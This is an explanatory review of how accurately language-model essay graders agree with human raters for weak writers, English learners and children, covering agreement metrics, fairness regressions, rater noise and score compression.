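# How accurately language models grade weak writers, language learners, children and non-standard text

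## How language models grade writing

Automated essay scoring uses software to score writing, either in place of a human rater or as a check on one. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program that predicted human scores from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Automated scores now count in university admissions tests and US state assessments of schoolchildren's writing.

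Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the research has turned to language models. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text, and they can score an essay without any training for that particular task. A language model used this way, called a language-model grader, usually works from a rubric, a written description of what an answer must achieve to earn each score.

### From essay to score

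*Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues, 2023) shows each step on a small scale. The study comes from Duolingo, which runs an English exam for second-language speakers. In the task it examines, test-takers see a short prompt, drawn at random from about 700, and have five minutes to respond. Raters use a rubric covering content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar to place each response in one of eight categories. Six are the levels of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR). The other two are for responses that cannot be scored, either because they are nearly empty or because they are off-topic or nonsensical.

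According to the Council of Europe's *The CEFR Levels*, the CEFR dates from 2001 and applies to any language. It defines six levels by what a learner can do: A1 and A2 (basic users), B1 and B2 (independent users), and C1 and C2 (proficient users). Researchers often merge neighbouring levels or scores into proficiency bands, such as low, medium and high, and report results for each band.

Yancey and colleagues sent each essay to OpenAI's GPT-4 in a fresh conversation. The instructions named the eight categories and, in most runs, included example essays on which two experts had agreed, with the same number for every category. GPT-4 returned a category, which the researchers converted to a number, with 0 for an unscorable response, 1 for A1, and so on up to 6 for C2.

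The researchers compared these numbers with a human rater's using quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement, corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement. With one example per category, GPT-4 reached 0.81. Two human raters reached 0.87 with each other on the 389 essays they both scored. Without examples or a detailed rubric, GPT-4 did no better than a program that used only the number of characters, and it put most essays in B1 and B2. A detailed rubric helped a good deal when GPT-4 had no examples, but added almost nothing once it had one for each category.

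This Duolingo rubric is holistic, meaning that it yields one overall score. An analytic rubric asks for a separate score on each of several criteria. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes BESTEP, an English test for Taiwanese college students whose writing section has six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. Not every criterion applies to every task, and raters score spelling only in the shortest one. A rubric also determines how much an error lowers the score. Human raters put one short BESTEP answer in the top band for its task even though it contained the phrase "the place I learn knowledges about my major".

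### Three kinds of grader

The oldest kind of automated grader uses code to measure features of a text that might signal quality, then predicts human scores from those measurements with a statistical model. Duolingo's system, which Yancey and colleagues used for comparison, measures 85 features, including rates of many types of grammatical error, sentence length, and the share of words at each CEFR level. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of short responses and reached a QWK of 0.84 on the same essays, slightly above GPT-4. Li and colleagues note that such systems agree well with human raters on the kinds of prompt used in training, but have often performed poorly in other genres and settings.

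Developers make a fine-tuned grader by taking an existing language model and training it further on essays that people have already scored. This takes far less data than training a model from scratch. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) reviews two experiments on the same 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. In the first, Wang and Gayed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and reached a QWK of 0.78, well above the result for GPT-4, a more capable model that was given only instructions. In the second, Gayed fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, a model that anyone can download, and reached 0.828.

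A prompted grader is a general model that scores from instructions and perhaps a few examples, with no further training. The Duolingo study used GPT-4 this way, and eight example essays brought it close to its best performance. Prompted graders are attractive when scored essays are scarce. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) reviews research showing that fine-tuned models still tend to score more accurately when scored essays are plentiful, but the comparisons date from 2023 to 2025 and prompted models have improved quickly since.

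A school can start using a prompted grader without any human-scored essays, but it then has no way of knowing how accurate the grader is on its own pupils. Feature-based and fine-tuned graders need human scores for training, and their builders can hold some of those scores back to check accuracy.

Providers of high-stakes tests have been cautious about letting language models determine the whole score. Huang and colleagues describe some providers that leave the final score to human raters and others that use only features people have defined. The current Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into components and limits any language model rating to one of them, so that its effect on the total score can be measured.

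### Where the human scores come from

All these agreement figures compare a machine's score with a human reference score, which comes from one or more trained raters. Test makers and researchers produce the reference score in quite different ways.

ELLIPSE, for example, is a carefully scored public collection of essays by US pupils in grades 8 to 12 who were still learning English. Crossley, Tian and colleagues report in *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus* that they recruited 26 raters, all with experience of teaching English as a second language. The raters studied the rubric and scored practice essays, first as a group and then alone, until their agreement was acceptable. At least two of them then scored each essay from 1 to 5, overall and on six separate traits, without knowing anything about the writer. If two scores differed by more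 than one point, the raters discussed the essay and could change their scores, which testing specialists call adjudication. The published score is the average of the two.

Even so, the raters differed. Before adjudication, their agreement on the overall score was 0.599 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and it was lower on every trait. Some raters were consistently harsher than others. A statistical model that separates rater severity from essay quality also flagged many essays whose scores did not fit the expected pattern, and Crossley and colleagues removed 2,408 of the original 8,890 essays as unreliably scored. They had already excluded any essay with fewer than 75% of its words spelled correctly. These steps are sensible for building a clean dataset, but they mean that testing a grader on ELLIPSE does not show how well it scores the weakest spellers or the essays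 that people found hardest to score consistently.

Other essay collections are scored differently. The most widely used, ASAP, comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 competition that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored. Two trained raters scored each essay. In the three prompts that *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) examines, they gave identical scores to 77.1%, 65.3% and 62.2% of essays. The official score is the sum of the two scores for some prompts and, Uto explains, the lower or higher one for others. The Brazilian collection Essay-BR, according to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), has one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them.

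Human markers can also show almost no agreement. In the data behind *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five independent markers ranked university-style physics essays, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.054.

Noise in the reference score puts a limit on how well any grader can appear to do. Uto works this out from a standard assumption of test theory: a rater's score X is the essay's true score T plus a random error e, so X = T + e. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between essays:

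reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of the error)

A perfect grader, which always returns T, would reach a QWK of about the square root of the reliability of the score it is compared with. Suppose half the variance in each rater's scores is error. Averaging two raters halves the error variance, so the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and the QWK ceiling is about 0.82. ELLIPSE is close to this case. Two raters agree at an average QWK of 0.501 across its six traits, and Uto estimates the ceiling at 0.816. For ASAP, the figures are 0.754 and 0.926.

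"As good as the agreement between two humans" is an easier standard to meet than it sounds. The average of two raters' scores is less noisy than either rater's scores, so a grader can agree with that average more closely than the raters agree with each other and still be less accurate than a single rater. Uto fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on ELLIPSE and got an agreement of 0.538. This was higher than the 0.501 between humans, but a grader with the same error as a single rater would have reached 0.577.

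The calculation also assumes that raters make errors independently. If both raters mark down unusual spelling more than the rubric warrants, averaging their scores doesn't remove the bias, and a grader with the same bias will look accurate.

### Second-language writers and English language learners

In this research, a writer's first language is the one they grew up with, which may differ from the language of the answer. It is not a measure of proficiency. The Duolingo sample, for example, included people who gave English as their first language but still had to take the test to study at an English-speaking institution. Some of them were probably from countries such as India, where English is an official language.

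"English language learner" is a US school classification. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* uses the shorter term "English learner" for people aged 3 to 21 who are in school or about to enter it and who meet one of several conditions about their language background. They must also have difficulties with English that may keep them from meeting state standards, succeeding in class or taking full part in society. A Turkish undergraduate who writes an essay in English is a second-language writer but does not fit this definition. An American pupil who grew up speaking Spanish and is now fluent in English does not fit it either.

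Pupils stop being classed as English learners as their English improves, so the make-up of the group changes with age. *English Learners in Public Schools* (2024), from the US government's education statistics agency, NCES, reports that 10.6% of public school pupils were English learners in fall 2021, with a share of 14.7% in kindergarten and 6.1% in grade 12. English learners in the later grades may include many recent arrivals. Crossley and colleagues suggest this is why the 8th-graders in ELLIPSE scored slightly higher on grammar than the 12th-graders.

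### Agreement across 65 studies

Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 that compared scores from generative language models with human scores. QWK values were available for 38 of the studies and ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most of these studies reported values above 0.30, but many values fell below 0.70, the level that researchers at the test maker ETS called preferable in 2012. Values also varied widely within a single study. Lee and colleagues (2024) reported values from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompting method and the dataset. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because some studies reported only their best result and others a full range.

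Agreement tended to be higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, with detailed rubrics that included example essays, and in studies that used standard public datasets rather than small classroom collections. Li and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from these observations. They had also planned to record whether each study fine-tuned its model, but too many papers left this unclear. GPT-4 appeared in 32 studies, GPT-3.5 in 22, Claude in five and Gemini in three, and newer versions have since replaced the models tested.

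The synthesis by Li and colleagues does not examine whether agreement varies with the writer's level, age or language. Of its 65 studies, 24 used essays by undergraduates and 19 used essays by secondary pupils, while only three focused on elementary pupils. 31 studies covered people writing in a second language and 22 covered people writing in their first. The essays were in English in 53 studies. The synthesis's tables of study characteristics do not record how well the writers wrote.

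The large public collections have similar gaps. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* describes PERSUADE 2.0, which holds more than 25,000 essays by US pupils, none below grade 6. Yancey and colleagues sampled across estimated CEFR levels because a random draw would have produced too few essays at the extremes. Even then, only about 12% of the human ratings were A1 or C2, so their QWK of 0.81 mostly measures agreement on the levels in between.

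A grader can have a small average error and still misgrade every writer in a small group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test-takers are at A1, and a grader places all 50 one level too high while its errors on the other 950 cancel out. Its average error is 0.05 of a level, yet it has misplaced all of the weakest writers. An accuracy figure describes the tested population, meaning the writers, tasks and languages on which it was measured. Weak writers, children and people writing in a second language may be few in that population or missing from it, so a grader that did well there may not be reliable for them.

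## How to measure error for one group of writers

To test a grader on one group, a researcher needs essays from that group, each with a machine score, M, and a human reference score, H. Several measures summarise the gap between M and H, but each leaves out different information, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions for the same writers.

### Signed and absolute error

The signed error on an essay is the machine score minus the human score:

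signed error = M − H

If the grader gives a 4 and the human rater a 3, the signed error is +1. The average signed error over a group shows whether the grader scores those writers too high or too low overall. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the average can be zero even when most of the scores are wrong.

The absolute error drops the sign:

absolute error = |M − H|

The mean absolute error is the average of |M − H|, where M is the model's score and H is the human score. It shows how far a typical score is from the human one, but not whether the model scores too high or too low. The mean squared error, the average of (M − H)², has the same limitation and gives more weight to large errors. One essay misscored by two points adds as much to the total as four essays misscored by one point each.

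Mean signed error and mean absolute error, even together, can miss errors that vary with score level. Suppose a grader raises the scores of the weakest third of a group by half a point, lowers those of the strongest third by half a point and scores everyone else correctly. The mean signed error is zero and the mean absolute error is 0.33. A grader that made the same half-point errors at random would produce the same two figures without favouring weak writers. Pulling high and low scores towards the middle is called score compression, and it is visible only when the errors are broken down by score level.

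### Exact and within-one-point agreement

Many studies report percentages instead. For N essays:

exact agreement = (number of essays with M = H) / N

within-one-point agreement = (number of essays with |M − H| ≤ 1) / N

Both depend heavily on how many points the scale has and how closely the scores cluster. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) gives the distribution of human scores on a spoken English test, marked from 1 to 4, for speakers of six first languages. The table shows how well a grader would do if it gave every response a 3, the most common score overall, without listening.

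| First language | Mean human score | Exact agreement | Within one point | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 2.29 | 34% | 89% | +0.71 | 0.76 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | 55% | 97% | +0.40 | 0.47 |
| Korean | 2.63 | 49% | 95% | +0.37 | 0.56 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | 51% | 95% | +0.26 | 0.53 |
| Spanish | 2.92 | 58% | 98% | +0.08 | 0.44 |
| German | 3.35 | 54% | 100% | −0.35 | 0.46 |

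Within-one-point agreement is at least 89% in every group, although the grader uses no information from the responses. The mean signed error reveals the problem for Japanese speakers, whose scores would rise by 0.71 of a point on average. It reveals much less for Spanish speakers, because the grading errors nearly cancel out. Exact agreement can also make a grader look better than it is. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out that giving every essay the most common score can be right 60% of the time or more.

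Researchers sometimes add within-one-point agreement when scores cluster. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports it for graduate-level essays by second-language writers because both the human and the machine scores stayed close to their averages, and such clustering can distort QWK. But clustering also makes within-one-point agreement easy to achieve.

A given percentage of agreement is much harder to reach on a long scale. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) studied essays by US third- and fourth-graders with total scores from 6 to 30. Two professional raters gave the same total to only 28% of essays and were within one point of each other on 63%, yet their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.91.

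### Standardised mean difference

The standardised mean difference (SMD) converts the average signed error into units of spread, so that results from different scales can be compared:

SMD = (mean of M − mean of H) / standard deviation of H

In 2012, ETS researchers suggested limits for it of 0.15 for all test-takers together and 0.10 for any one group. These limits are still widely used.

The SMD is based on the average signed error, so scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. It is also divided by the standard deviation, so the same average error produces a larger SMD in a group whose scores vary less. Suppose a grader scores two groups an average of 0.08 of a point too high. In a group whose human scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the SMD is 0.08 and the grader passes. In a beginners' class with a standard deviation of 0.6, the SMD is 0.13 and the grader fails.

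ETS's open-source evaluation software, RSMTool, no longer uses the 2012 version of the SMD for groups because, according to RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, it was very sensitive to score distributions. The software now rescales all the machine scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, does the same to all the human scores, and averages the difference within each group. This makes the results comparable across groups but removes any error that all groups share, so a grader that scores everyone half a point too high gets a difference of zero for every group.

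### Why QWK is hard to compare between groups

QWK remains the measure that most studies of automated scoring have in common. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models scoring children's short answers, collected 890 values of it. RSMTool computes QWK with a formula that it credits to Haberman (2019), in *Measures of Agreement Versus Measures of Prediction Accuracy*. An equivalent way to write it is:

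QWK = 1 − mean squared error / (variance of M + variance of H + (mean of M − mean of H)²)

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) depends on the grader's error divided by the spread of the scores. A group can therefore have a lower QWK either because the grader makes larger errors or because the writers' scores are closer together.

A grader can have the same error in two groups but a lower QWK in the group whose scores vary less. For example, a grader might have a mean squared error of 0.3 in both groups and match the human average score in each. In a group of mixed ability, where machine and human scores both have a variance of 1.0, its QWK is 1 − 0.3/2.0, or 0.85. In a class of similar ability, where both variances are 0.4, its QWK is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or 0.625. The grader meets the usual minimum of 0.70 with the mixed group but not with the class. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration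 of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, trace that minimum to the idea that the machine should account for about half the variance in scores.

A wide spread of scores can also hide a larger error. If both variances are 2.0, the mean squared error can double to 0.6 while the QWK stays at 0.85.

Huang and Wilson's results seem to include a real case of lower QWK without larger error. GPT-4o's average squared error on total scores was almost identical for English language learners and other pupils, and very slightly lower for the learners, but its QWK with the human rater was 0.67 for the learners and 0.74 for the others. Given the formula for QWK, the learners' scores almost certainly covered a narrower range.

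Other versions of kappa have similar problems. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, constructed two sets of 100 essays marked pass or fail. In each set, the machine agreed with the human on 80 essays. Kappa was 0.60 in the set where half the essays had passed and 0.49 in the set where 80% had. They note that correlation is no substitute, because a grader that consistently scores several points too high can still correlate highly with human scores.

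In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena found that the way two raters' scores are combined can change the result. On one ASAP prompt, the same algorithm reached 0.675 when trained and tested on the average of the two scores, and 0.702 on their sum. They recommend looking at the full table of machine scores against human scores, which shows where on the scale the disagreements fall.

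### Regression to the mean

Breaking errors down by score level creates another problem. An essay can get the lowest score because it is weak, because the rater was unusually harsh, or both. The essays that one rater scores lowest therefore deserve slightly higher scores, on average, than they received. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The less reliable the human score, the larger the effect. In the simplest case:

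expected true score = mean + reliability × (H − mean)

Suppose human scores run from 1 to 5 with a mean of 3 and a reliability of 0.8. Essays that received a 1 have an expected true score of 3 + 0.8 × (1 − 3), or 1.4. A grader that always gave the true score would therefore appear, on average, 0.4 of a point too generous to these essays and 0.4 too harsh on essays that received a 5. Score compression produces the same pattern.

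Collecting more human scores for each essay reduces the effect. Averaging two raters' scores raises the reliability from 0.8 to 0.89 and cuts the apparent generosity to the weakest essays to about 0.22. Two raters are not enough when they are less consistent. ELLIPSE's averaged trait scores have a reliability of about 0.67, so a perfect grader would still seem to score an essay two points below the mean about 0.67 of a point too high.

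If two raters have scored every essay independently, you can check for this by sorting the essays by the first rater's score and measuring the grader's error against the second rater's. In the example above, essays that the first rater gave a 1 would average 1.4 from both the second rater and a perfect grader, so the apparent generosity disappears. The check doesn't work if the raters discussed the essays and revised their scores, because their errors are then no longer independent.

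This problem is smaller for groups defined by first language or age. Harsh and lenient ratings tend to cancel out within such a group, so rater noise alone does not shift its mean signed error. But an imprecise grader can shift it if the group's scores cluster at one end of the scale.

Loukina and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated grader. They took the human scores from the spoken English test, added random noise, and trained a simple statistical model to predict the original scores from the noisy ones. The model had no information about anyone's first language, and its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.83. Because the noisy scores were imperfect information, the model's predictions were closer to the middle of the scale, so it overscored the weakest responses and underscored the strongest.

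German speakers, who had many top scores, were scored 0.13 of a standard deviation too low on average, and Japanese speakers, who had many low scores, were scored 0.11 too high. Both differences exceed the 0.10 limit. When Loukina and colleagues drew a sample in which every language group had the same distribution of human scores, all the differences fell below 0.02.

If such a grader replaced human raters, German speakers' average would still drop from 3.35 to 3.16. The remedy is a grader that is more accurate at the ends of the scale, so looking for something unusual in German speakers' English would waste time.

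### Three regression measures

A researcher who wants to know whether a grader treats a group differently can use regression, a statistical method that estimates how much of the variation in one quantity other quantities account for. Loukina and colleagues proposed three measures of this kind for automated speech scoring. Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage in Writing*, applied them to essays by upper elementary pupils, and later studies often credit the measures to them. The original definitions are:

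- **Overall score accuracy** predicts the squared error, (M − H)², from the writer's group. It shows whether the grader is less accurate for some groups, in either direction.
- **Overall score difference** predicts the signed error, M − H, from the group. It shows whether the grader is more generous to some groups than to others.
- **Conditional score difference** predicts the signed error from the human score alone, then adds the group and records the improvement. It shows whether the grader treats groups differently when their members have the same human score.

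Loukina and colleagues report each result as R², the share of the variation in error that the group accounts for. R² depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the error. Suppose a grader is half a point harsher on second-language writers than on everyone else, and errors within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7. If second-language writers make up half the sample, R² is about 11%. If they make up 3%, it is about 1.5%, although the grader is just as harsh on them. A report should therefore also give the difference in points.

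The measures can disagree, even about an obviously unfair grader. One of Loukina and colleagues' simulated graders ignored the response and used only the test-taker's home country and the country where they took the test. It looked almost perfectly fair by overall score difference, with an R² of 0.2%, because it gave each nationality roughly its usual average score. It looked much less fair by conditional score difference, with an R² of 20.7%.

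Two ways of measuring error also gave opposite results for a working speech-scoring engine. On average, the engine's score minus the human score was 0.11 lower for German speakers than for Spanish speakers. Among test-takers with the same human score, however, the engine scored German speakers 0.16 higher. German speakers had many high human scores, which the engine tended to lower, and this outweighed that advantage.

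Later papers describe overall score difference inconsistently. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, follow the original definition and use it to check whether a grader over- or underestimates a group. Huang and Wilson define it as the absolute difference, |M − H|, but still interpret it as showing over- or underprediction, which an absolute difference cannot show. RSMTool's documentation may have added to the confusion by giving the correct formula, M − H, but calling it "absolute error".

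The choice between signed and absolute error changes what the results mean. Huang and Wilson report a coefficient of +0.693 for English language learners with PEG, a modern descendant of Project Essay Grade. If they used signed error, PEG scored learners more generously. If they used absolute error, PEG made larger errors on learners' essays, perhaps by scoring them too low.

Their other results show why one measure is not enough. On total scores, overall score accuracy and overall score difference flagged PEG but none of the three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Conditional score difference flagged all three models but not PEG. Group membership added only 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points of R² for the models, and R² has no sign, so it does not show whether the models favoured or penalised learners.

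### Why controlling for the human score is not enough

Conditional score difference compares writers who have equal human scores. This is less fair than comparing writers of equal ability, because a noisy human score captures only part of the difference in ability.

Consider two groups with average true scores of 2.5 and 3.5, and a human score with a reliability of 0.8 within each. Take the essays that received a 3. In the weaker group a 3 is above average and probably owes a little to a lenient rater, so the expected true score is 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.9. In the stronger group it is 3.5 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 3.1. A perfect grader would give these essays 2.9 and 3.1 on average. It would seem to penalise the weaker group by 0.2 of a point, when it has only picked up a real difference that the human score missed. In general:

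apparent difference = (1 − reliability) × difference between the groups' average scores

This may explain much of what Loukina and colleagues found with the working speech engine. Two human raters' scores on that test correlated at only 0.66. If that was the reliability within each language group, a perfect grader would appear to score German speakers 0.15 higher than Spanish speakers with the same human score, and Japanese speakers 0.21 lower. The measured differences were 0.16 and 0.33, so rater noise could account for nearly all of the German result and about two-thirds of the Japanese one.

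Controlling for one rater's score can make a grader look harsher than it is on groups with lower average scores, which often include English language learners and younger pupils. The grader may not be harsh on them at all.

Johnson and McCaffrey propose a correction in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023). They call a grader fair if, among writers with the same true score, its scores do not depend on group. Nobody can observe the true score, but if two raters have scored some of the responses, their disagreements show how much of the variance in human scores is noise. Errors-in-variables regression subtracts that noise before estimating the difference between groups.

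Johnson and McCaffrey tried this method on three reading questions for middle-school pupils. Each question had more than 16,000 responses, about 5% of which a second rater had also scored. The grader was very simple and used only pairs of characters. On one question, marked on a four-point scale, it scored Asian pupils 0.22 points higher than American Indian and Alaska Native pupils with the same estimated true score. On the other two, the largest gaps between any groups were about 0.05 and 0.06 points. The statistical test still flagged the question with the 0.05 gap, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a sample that large.

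The correction removes random noise but not a bias that the raters share, so Johnson and McCaffrey want the raters' fairness checked first.

### A minimum report

For each group, and for each score level within it, a report on a grader should give at least the number of essays, the mean signed error, the mean absolute error and the agreement between two human raters.

A large study can contain very few writers from the group being measured. Yang and colleagues drew on the large PERSUADE 2.0 collection, but five of the six topics they tested had only 26 to 60 essays by non-native writers, an average of about 4 to 10 for each of the six score levels. They weighted these essays more heavily in their regressions, which stops the majority from dominating the result but adds no information about non-native writers. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans Scoring Systems and the Risk of Bias* recommends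 deliberately collecting extra responses from small groups. The number needed depends on how large an error would matter. When a score level has only a few essays from the group, it is better to merge it with neighbouring levels than to drop the breakdown by score.

Human agreement has to be reported by group because part of every measured error belongs to the rater. Casabianca and colleagues give the relationship:

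mean squared error against the true score = mean squared error against H − rater error variance

The rater error variance is half the average squared difference between two raters' scores. Suppose a grader has a mean squared error of 0.5 for both second-language and first-language writers, and the rater error variance is 0.3 for the second-language essays and 0.1 for the first-language essays. Subtracting the rater error variance gives the grader's own error, which is 0.2 for second-language writers and 0.4 for first-language writers, even though the mean squared errors are equal.

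Casabianca and colleagues recommend converting this corrected error into a proportion of the variance in true scores. The proportion is useful for judging a grader on a whole test population, but it has the same problem as QWK with groups whose scores have a narrow range. The corrected error itself is safer for comparing groups.

Few studies have enough double-scored essays to make this correction for each group. In Huang and Wilson's study, a second rater scored 57 of the 541 essays. About 40% of the pupils were English language learners, so the human benchmark for them probably comes from about two dozen essays, spread across two grades and scored on a 25-point scale.

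## Testing a grader on weak writing

In this research, a weak essay is usually one that human raters scored near the bottom of the scale. Language models often score such essays higher than the raters did. But some models grade so harshly that they score all essays too low, including weak ones, and one way of setting up a grader made it more accurate on the weakest essays than on better ones.

Earlier tests had already found that ChatGPT gives fewer extreme scores than human graders do. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave ChatGPT 4o about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of argumentative essays by US secondary pupils, scored from 1 to 6. The prompt included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received it. ChatGPT still gave more 3s and 4s than the human raters did, and it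 never gave a 6. But its average score for each group of pupils was close to the human average. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, report that Flodén (2025) found ChatGPT 3.5 gave fewer extreme marks than teachers did on 463 master's-level exam answers.

### Six models on three sets of essays

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) examines how grading error changes from the bottom of the scale to the top. It tests three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini) and three from Meta (Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout). Each model was prompted with the essay question, the rubric, the score range and the essay, and returned a score with a short explanation.

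The essays came from three sources. ASAP Task 1 has 1,783 essays with one overall score from 1 to 6, and ASAP Task 7 has 1,569 shorter ones with a total score from 0 to 12. Pupils in grades 7 to 10 wrote both sets. Mathew and colleagues also took 1,917 essays from DREsS, written by undergraduates learning English, with total scores from 3 to 15. The table gives each model's QWK with the first human rater, or with the only human score for DREsS.

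| Compared with the human score | ASAP Task 1 | ASAP Task 7 | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 0.72 | 0.72 | none |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

These values are low, but the models ranked essays better than the table suggests, because QWK also falls when a grader is harsher overall or uses a narrower range of scores. Llama 3's scores on Task 1 had a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores.

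Mathew and colleagues then calculated the signed error on each essay (model score minus human score) and grouped the results by human score. The models generally compressed the scale, scoring weak essays higher than humans did and the best essays lower. The error fell in a roughly straight line as the human score rose.

How far the models scored above or below the human raters varied by model and task. On DREsS, Llama 2 overrated essays at most score levels, while the other five models overrated weak essays and underrated strong ones. On Task 7, most models scored slightly below the raters at most levels. On Task 1, Llama 2 and GPT-5 mini overrated the weakest essays, while the other four models gave those essays scores close to the human ones.

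A grader that gives nearly every essay a low score will look accurate on the weakest ones, because it cannot underrate an essay that raters gave the lowest possible score. GPT-3.5 seems to have graded this way on Task 1. It matched the raters fairly well on the weakest essays, but its mean absolute error over the whole set was about 2.8 points on a scale that spans five points.

Mathew and colleagues read the essays with the largest scoring errors to see why the models and raters disagreed. The overrated essays were often readable but short, with little support for their claims and some mistakes in grammar or spelling. The models tended to give credit for addressing the question even when the argument was thin. They also marked down long, well-developed essays for small mistakes that the raters had not penalized. An automatic checker found at least one error in every essay with a top human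 score. Short length and thin development are plausible reasons for the overrating, but the study did not test them by changing an essay and scoring it again.

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 mini had a smaller average error than GPT-4.1 on both ASAP tasks and a larger one on DREsS, but it is a small, cheap version of GPT-5, so the two models differ in more than generation. Llama 4 Scout agreed with the raters less than Llama 3 did on ASAP and more on DREsS. Telling the models the pupil's grade level, or showing them two scored essays, helped only in some cases.

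### How compression affects groups

A straight line is enough to show what compression does. Suppose a grader follows this rule on a scale from 1 to 5:

machine score = 1.5 + 0.5 × true score

Its error on any essay is then:

error = machine score − true score = 1.5 − 0.5 × true score

The error is zero for a true score of 3, positive below that and negative above it. The grader overrates a group whose true scores average 2 by 0.5, giving it an average of 2.5, and underrates a group that averages 4 by the same amount, giving it 3.5. The grader has no information about groups and gives any two writers with the same true score the same machine score. The groups' average errors differ only because their average true scores differ.

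The rule also halves every difference. The two groups are two points apart in true scores and one point apart in machine scores. A pupil who improves from 1 to 3 over a year appears to go from 2 to 3.

A real grader's line can be much flatter than this. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), researchers fitted such lines to the marks several models gave to physics solutions. The line for ChatGPT-o1 started at 88.29 and had a slope of 0.1056, so a solution a human marked at 0 would get about 88, and one marked at 50 would get about 94. The researchers suspect that having the models mark solutions in batches contributed to the clustering of marks.

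In the rule, the slope of 0.5 sets the amount of compression, and the starting value of 1.5 affects how generous the grader is overall. With a starting value of 0.5, the grader would compress scores just as much but score nobody too high. It would give the right score to an essay worth 1, underrate one worth 2 by half a point, and underrate one worth 4 by a point and a half. A harsh grader can therefore underrate weak writers, even though it underrates strong writers by more.

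Several recent tests found graders harsh in this way. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five models that anyone can download on ASAP 2.0, DREsS and ELLIPSE, the collection of essays by US English language learners. Nearly all the average errors were negative, meaning the models scored lower than the human raters. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar in the ELLIPSE essays about a full point below the human raters on a five-point scale. It scored cohesion, meaning how well the parts of an essay connect, only 0.12 points too low when the prompt simply named the traits.

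### Separating compression from noise

Noisy human scores produce a similar pattern through regression to the mean, and the two effects add together. For example, if the average true score is 3 and human scores have a reliability of 0.8, essays that a rater scored 1 have an expected true score of 1.4. The compressed grader above gives these essays 2.2 on average, so they look overrated by 1.2 points. Compression accounts for 0.8 of that, and noise in the human score accounts for the other 0.4.

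Mathew and colleagues grouped essays by one rater's score and measured the error against the same score, so their results include some of this noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* removes it for the same two ASAP tasks, 1 and 7, by sorting essays by one rater's score and measuring the models' error against the other's. On both tasks, all eleven models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, became harsher relative to the second rater as the essays got better. The median change was 0.72 points on Task 1 and 3.28 points on Task 7, which has a 12-point range. The same comparison between the two human raters showed the opposite trend, so rater noise cannot explain the result.

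The pattern was absent on ASAP Task 2. It was reversed on Task 8, which asks for a long narrative, where the models were harsher on weak essays than on strong ones. Even on Task 7, compression did not necessarily mean that weak writers got too much credit, because the eleven models scored the essays between 2.9 and 4.7 points too low on average.

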